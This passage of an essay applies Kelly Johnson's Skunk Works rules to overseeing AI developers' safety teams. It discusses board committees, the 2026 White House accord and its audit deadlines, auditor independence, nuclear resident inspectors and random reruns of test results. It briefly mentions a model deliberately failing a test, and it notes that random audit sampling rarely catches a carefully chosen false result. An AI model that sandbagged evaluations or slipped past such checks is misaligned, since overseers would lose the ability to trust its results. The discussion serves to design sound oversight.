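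Rule 13 therefore transfers to an AI safety team only if it limits how overseers get access, not whether they get it. Some refusals will still be justified, and the developer should treat each one like a declared exception. It should tell the board committee and the evaluator in writing what it is withholding, who could do harm with it and when the refusal expires. A refusal to hand over a list of working attacks on a filter might expire once the developer had fixed the flaws they exploit. Withholding the minutes of a release meeting would be harder to justify, because the developer would have trouble naming anyone who could do harm with them.

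## The customer's office, mutual trust and the choice of auditor

An outsider with good access can find a problem, but someone also needs the power to act on it. On Johnson's projects, that was the job of the customer's project office, which rule 2 requires to be small but "strong." Rule 12 calls for mutual trust and daily contact between that office and the contractor. Rule 7 gives the contractor more responsibility than usual for finding its own suppliers, which becomes risky when the contractor is an AI developer and the supplier is its auditor.

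### Six officials who could decide

On the U-2 and SR-71, the CIA and the Air Force together never had more than six representatives at the Skunk Works. Good Science Project quotes Johnson as saying he could phone the officer who ran the matching project office at Wright Field and get a decision the same morning. That officer stayed until the project ended, so Johnson didn't have to explain the airplane to a newcomer every year or two.

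The model for this was probably Benjamin Kelsey, a young lieutenant and pilot who handled the XP-38 fighter for the Army in 1938. When Lockheed needed a decision, Kelsey made it on the spot. Johnson thought Kelsey had more authority in 1938 than many four-star generals did by 1985.

The customer trusted Lockheed with a great deal. Core Memory's *Kelly Johnson, Skunk Works* quotes the terms under which Lockheed took "full responsibility" for one secret aircraft, from its design to its maintenance in the field. But the six officials had a lot of expert help. They could consult the engineers at Wright Field, and Gardner's committee had already examined the U-2's design.

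Rule 2 counterbalances most of the other rules. Johnson could have few people, write few reports, skip repeated inspections, fly his own prototypes and keep strangers out because a competent customer could ask him anything and stop paying. A developer that adopted those rules without rule 2 would have Johnson's freedom but nobody to oversee it as the Air Force oversaw him. The X-33 program came close to this because NASA could see the trouble with the fuel tank but couldn't make Lockheed Martin respond.

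### Cheyenne and Sea Shadow

Lockheed developed the Cheyenne attack helicopter for the Army in the 1960s. Johnson had Jack Real, who was to run the program, and six of Real's supervisors shadow the Skunk Works for six months to learn its methods. Within another six months, Real's purchasing department was larger than Johnson's whole engineering department, which was working on seven projects.

Johnson blamed the customer, the Army. Ten Army test centers and bases had a part in buying new weapons, and no single person could speak for all of them. When the Army canceled the contract, 145 of its people were involved, about 24 times as many as the government had at the Skunk Works for the U-2 and SR-71.

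The Cheyenne program may have drawn so many overseers partly because it was in trouble. The helicopter's rotor was hard to control, and a crash in March 1969 killed a test pilot. A smaller Army office wouldn't have fixed the rotor, but it might have decided sooner what to do about it.

The Navy's fifty overseers on the stealth ship Sea Shadow were experts in ordinary ships, not in stealth. They were there to enforce the usual rules, including the one about the paint locker. But a ship is only as hard to see on radar as its most visible part, and one badly shaped periscope could have made Sea Shadow look bigger than a barn on radar. Rich had therefore asked Lockheed's shipbuilders to give his stealth mathematicians the final say on the design. Sea Shadow eventually went to sea, but the Navy never ordered more.

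An AI developer could easily end up with overseers like these. Fifty reviewers could confirm that a safety team had filled in every form, yet be unable to tell whether its test for biological weapons was any good. Two people who could judge the test, and hold up the release if it was bad, would be a stronger office.

### Who could refuse a model

The Air Force understood airplanes, could refuse them, and paid with money that didn't come from Lockheed. Four bodies could play its part for a safety team, but each lacks something:

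| Possible customer | Expertise | Power to refuse | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board committee | Often thin, because directors are part-time | Strong, if the company's rules let it block a release | The developer |
| Paid auditor | Good on controls, often weaker on models | Can refuse to sign a favorable report, but can't stop a release | The developer |
| Government institute | Strong, with access to secret knowledge of weapons | Usually none | Taxpayers |
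| Regulator | Uneven, because developers compete for the same staff | Strong in the EU, where it can restrict sales | Taxpayers, or fees that companies have to pay |

The board committee has the most useful power, since it can act before a release and without going to court. A committee that lacks expertise can hire staff, and OpenAI's has a machine learning professor as its chair. The committee's dependence on the developer's money is harder to fix, especially if directors receive shares that a delay would make less valuable.

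A government institute's staff can understand a model, and the developer doesn't pay them, but in Britain and the United States they mostly advise. The American arrangement is also hard for the public to assess. An executive order of June 2, 2026, led to a voluntary framework under which the federal government reviews frontier models, but the administration kept the framework confidential. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocates asked President Trump on September 9 to publish it.

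Johnson's customers also worked in secret, so secrecy alone doesn't make a bad customer. But the reasons for hiding dangerous results don't apply to the review procedure. Unless the government publishes that procedure, outsiders can't tell whether officials are acting like Gardner's committee or only receiving an early copy of the model.

Later that month Trump was also planning a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). That is about the right size by Johnson's standards. Whether it could act as a customer would depend on whether its members could understand an evaluation and whether a developer had to wait for their answer.

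Of the four, only a regulator can refuse a model against the wishes of the whole company. But it usually acts slowly, and its formal powers are hard to use on a disagreement that comes up ten days before a release.

A developer could get closest to rule 2 by giving the board committee its own project office of perhaps four to six technical staff. The committee would hire them and set their pay, and the chief executive could not dismiss them. They would talk to the safety team every day, read the outside evaluator's full report and advise the committee on whether to lift a hold on a release. The safety manager would be their counterpart, with the authority to give them access to a record or arrange a test the same morning they asked.

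The customer's office would partly be a second safety team on the same payroll as the first, so the regulator has to remain in the background, with its own right to see the model. But the office's staff would have one advantage over the first team, because they would not have built the safeguards or run the tests they were judging. Rule 2 transfers to an AI developer only if the customer's office has both technical staff and the power to refuse, since a small office would be weak without them.

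### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and senior executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is two pages long, including a page of signatures. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) follows the accord's text closely.

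Under the accord, each company sets up four layers of controls and audits. It runs internal controls that monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment and keep the models from hacking into systems. It empowers an internal team to make sure those controls work and any problems are fixed. An independent "external auditor or evaluator" also assesses whether the controls are working. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company deals with what they find.

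The accord sensibly separates the people who run the controls from the people who check them. The auditor also reports to the board committee, so its findings don't have to pass through the chief executive.

But it has some large gaps as a substitute for a customer. None of the four layers gives anyone the power to block a release. The auditor assesses only whether controls are "operating as intended," so a weak filter could pass. And because a company may choose either an auditor or an evaluator, it could meet the commitment without any outsider testing a model.

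The accord is also voluntary, and Mascellino notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories accepted, however, that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law eventually.

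The original text had no dates. On December 3, the companies met the administration's AI task force, whose chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and agreed to these, as Stan reported:

| Deadline | What each company committed to |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
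| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The last item is less strict than the others because each company need only "aim to" hold the board meeting by that date, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

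A company has to hire its auditor a month before it has to have any standards for the auditor to check, which is a little odd. If it doesn't yet have a suitable board committee, its executives could also choose both the auditor and the standards before the committee first meets. Under rule 10, by contrast, Johnson and his customer agreed on the specifications before signing a contract.

Auditors have no deadline for finishing. Audits of whether a company's security controls worked over time commonly cover three to twelve months. If an AI auditor covered the six months from January 31 and took six weeks to write up the results, its report would appear in mid-September 2027, almost a year after the accord. A developer that released a model every two months would have released three more by then.

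Still, the deadlines are better than a promise with no dates, and six rivals agreed to them within about nine weeks of signing. On January 1, journalists can ask each company who its auditor is. They will learn something useful even if a company refuses to answer or names a firm with no experience of AI models. The companies could greatly strengthen the commitment by adding a date for the first completed audit and publishing what the auditor agreed to examine.

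### When the supplier is the auditor

Johnson wanted his suppliers to have the same freedom his customers gave him. He wrote that this cut red tape and let everyone "concentrate on the product instead of a system." He usually went back to companies he trusted, such as Pratt & Whitney, and thought ordinary commercial bidding often worked better than the military's procedures.

This was reasonable because Johnson suffered if he chose badly, since a poor engine would have ruined his airplane. A safety team is in the same position when it buys computing power, hires biologists to write test questions or pays hackers to attack its filter, so rule 7 applies as written to those purchases.

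An auditor is different because the developer can benefit from a bad audit, at least until something goes wrong. A careless audit costs less, takes less time and is more likely to produce a favorable report. Even an honest executive may prefer the more lenient of two auditors because that one seems to understand the business better, and auditors will learn that favorable reports help them win contracts.

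Financial auditing had this problem long before AI. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and another $27 million for consulting and other work. Enron collapsed the next year, after Andersen had approved accounts that hid much of Enron's debt. In the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, Congress required a committee of independent directors, rather than managers, to hire and oversee a public company's auditor and set its pay, though the company still pays for the audit. The act also barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and required the partner in charge of an audit to rotate off after five years.

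An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives unusually direct evidence that the choice of auditor matters. Factories there hired their own auditors to measure their pollution. The auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but when researchers had the readings taken again, 59 percent did. Esther Duflo and three other economists then changed the system for a randomly chosen group of plants. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate work.

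The new auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants cut their pollution. The economists made several changes at once, so their results, published in 2013, don't show how much each one contributed. Measuring smoke again is also much easier than settling a dispute about whether an AI model is dangerous. But under the old system, most auditors knew how to take the measurements, and their reports were still almost worthless.

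The White House accord doesn't define who is qualified to be an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods and an independent review of the auditors' work. She also wants auditors to disclose their business relationships with a developer before they start, and to state in the report what they did not examine.

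Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI audits, so she would benefit if developers had to hire accredited firms like hers. In the Federal News Network commentary *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another auditor with a similar interest argues that rules would protect careful auditors from competitors who undercut them by doing less. That argument is self-serving but probably correct, because a buyer who wants only a certificate will tend to choose the cheapest one.

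Strict accreditation could have drawbacks, however. An accounting firm may be very good at checking whether a control exists but not know how to tell whether a model is deliberately failing a test. A small research group may have the opposite strengths but be unable to afford accreditation. Desai accepts that neither kind of expertise is enough for every part of the job. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, adds that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, so a qualification that made sense in 2026 might be out of date by 2028.

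Lawmakers have been cautious about requiring audits. A draft of California's SB 53 would have made large developers hire independent auditors, but the legislature removed that section before passing the bill in September 2025. The EU's Code of Practice expects outside evaluators for most of the riskiest models, but it lets developers go ahead without one if they have searched properly and found nobody qualified. That exception is realistic while there are so few qualified evaluators.

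An evaluator can refuse the developer's money. METR has relied mainly on donations and has generally not taken payment from developers for its evaluations. But its purpose is to test unreleased models, and it still needs developers' permission to do that. A developer that disliked one of its reports could invite another evaluator next time.

This is why the power to choose and dismiss the auditor matters more than whose bank account the fee comes from. Anthropic has gone part of the way by letting its Long-Term Benefit Trust approve the outside reviewers of its risk reports. A developer could go further:

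- The board committee picks the auditor, ideally from a list that a regulator has approved.
- The contract lasts for a fixed term, such as two years, at a fixed fee, and the developer can't end it early because of a finding.
- The auditor sells the developer nothing else during that time and did not help to design the controls.
- A second auditor rechecks a small sample of the work, as the economists did in Gujarat.

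Random assignment would be better still, but it would need more qualified auditors than there are now. An auditor drawn at random might know a lot about network security and nothing about biology. For now, a safety team can use rule 7 to choose its ordinary suppliers, but the rule should not apply to anyone who checks the team. Letting executives choose the auditor would make the developer harder to check while appearing to make it easier.

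### Trust, capture and resident inspectors

Rule 12, on mutual trust, is hard to apply. But trust greatly reduced the correspondence between Johnson and his customers, and it let both sides admit problems early. Mutual trust can likewise let an evaluator ask a safety team awkward questions informally, and let the team share a worrying result before anyone knows what it means.

The danger is capture, in which overseers come to serve the interests of the people they oversee. This can happen without bribery, because an evaluator who shares an office with a safety team will make friends there and learn to see the work as the team does. The evaluator may also hope for a job at the developer, which probably pays much better.

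Since the late 1970s, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed its own inspectors at nuclear power plants, usually at least two at each site. They see the plant every day, as Johnson wanted his customers to see his airplanes. Under the commission's rules, the plant's owner must give them free office space and the same access as regular employees, and the staff must not warn each other that an inspector is coming.

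The owner can't choose these inspectors or send them away. Plants have to pay fees to the commission, but they owe the same fees whether or not they like the findings. The commission has also long limited an inspector's time at one plant. The limit was five years and later became seven.

A rotation limit conflicts with Johnson's preference, since he wanted his counterpart at Wright Field to stay with a project until the end. When an inspector leaves, years of knowledge about the plant are lost and the replacement will miss things at first, but an inspector who never leaves may stop noticing faults that have always been there. Johnson's customers could leave one officer in place because a project lasted only a few years and ended with an airplane that other people would fly. A nuclear plant runs for decades, and if all goes well, there is never a serious event that shows whether the inspector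 was doing a good job.

Rotating inspectors doesn't protect the managers above them. In late 2001 the commission's staff wanted the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to shut down by the end of the year so its owner could check for cracks in the top of the reactor vessel. The owner asked for more time, and managers at the commission let the plant run until mid-February. In March, workers found that leaking acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. The commission's inspector general concluded that a wish to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown had strongly influenced the decision.

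The resident inspectors hadn't caught the corrosion either, even though the acid had been leaking for years, so being stationed at a reactor doesn't guarantee that inspectors will notice its faults. But the decision to wait was made at headquarters, where no rotation limit applied and staff were sympathetic to the owner's financial argument. A board committee is in much the same position when a chief executive tells it what a two-week delay would cost.

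The assessors whom OpenAI invited in November 2026 to work on its premises are the closest thing AI has to resident inspectors. They have desks there and talk with staff, but they have no right to be there without OpenAI's agreement. That makes them more vulnerable to pressure than nuclear inspectors, so a rotation limit matters more for them.

Seven years would be far too long. An assessor who started seven years ago would have begun with GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent page. Two years seems more reasonable, with a month or two of overlap so that the new assessor can learn the job. Since only a few organizations can do this work, they should rotate individual assessors but keep working with the same developer. An assessor should also wait a year or so before taking a job at the developer. Some good people will turn the work down because of that, but without the wait, an assessor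 would have a reason to please a prospective employer.

The best way to protect trust is to check a small sample of the work. Suppose a safety team hands over 200 test results and the evaluator picks 30 at random to run again. If 20 of the 200 are seriously wrong, the evaluator has about a 97 percent chance of picking at least one. With only ten reruns, the chance is about 66 percent. The evaluator can accept the other results without much argument, which saves nearly as much time as trusting all of them.

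Rerunning a random sample of results works against carelessness and widespread cheating, but is unlikely to catch one carefully chosen lie. If only two of the 200 results are wrong, 30 random reruns will find at least one of them about 28 percent of the time. The evaluator should always rerun the few results on which the release depends, such as the score closest to a danger threshold, and choose the rest at random. The team must not know which results will be rerun until it has handed over everything.

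Daily contact also needs brief written records. If an evaluator and a safety manager agree in conversation to drop a test, one of them can write a line with the date, the test and the reason. A new assessor or an inspector general could later use these notes to judge whether the two had been cooperating properly or going easy on each other out of friendship.

Rule 12 transfers as long as the overseer keeps checking and the developer can't punish the overseer for what it finds. A safety team confident in its work has little reason to object, since every rerun that matches the original result gives outsiders more reason to believe the results nobody has rerun.
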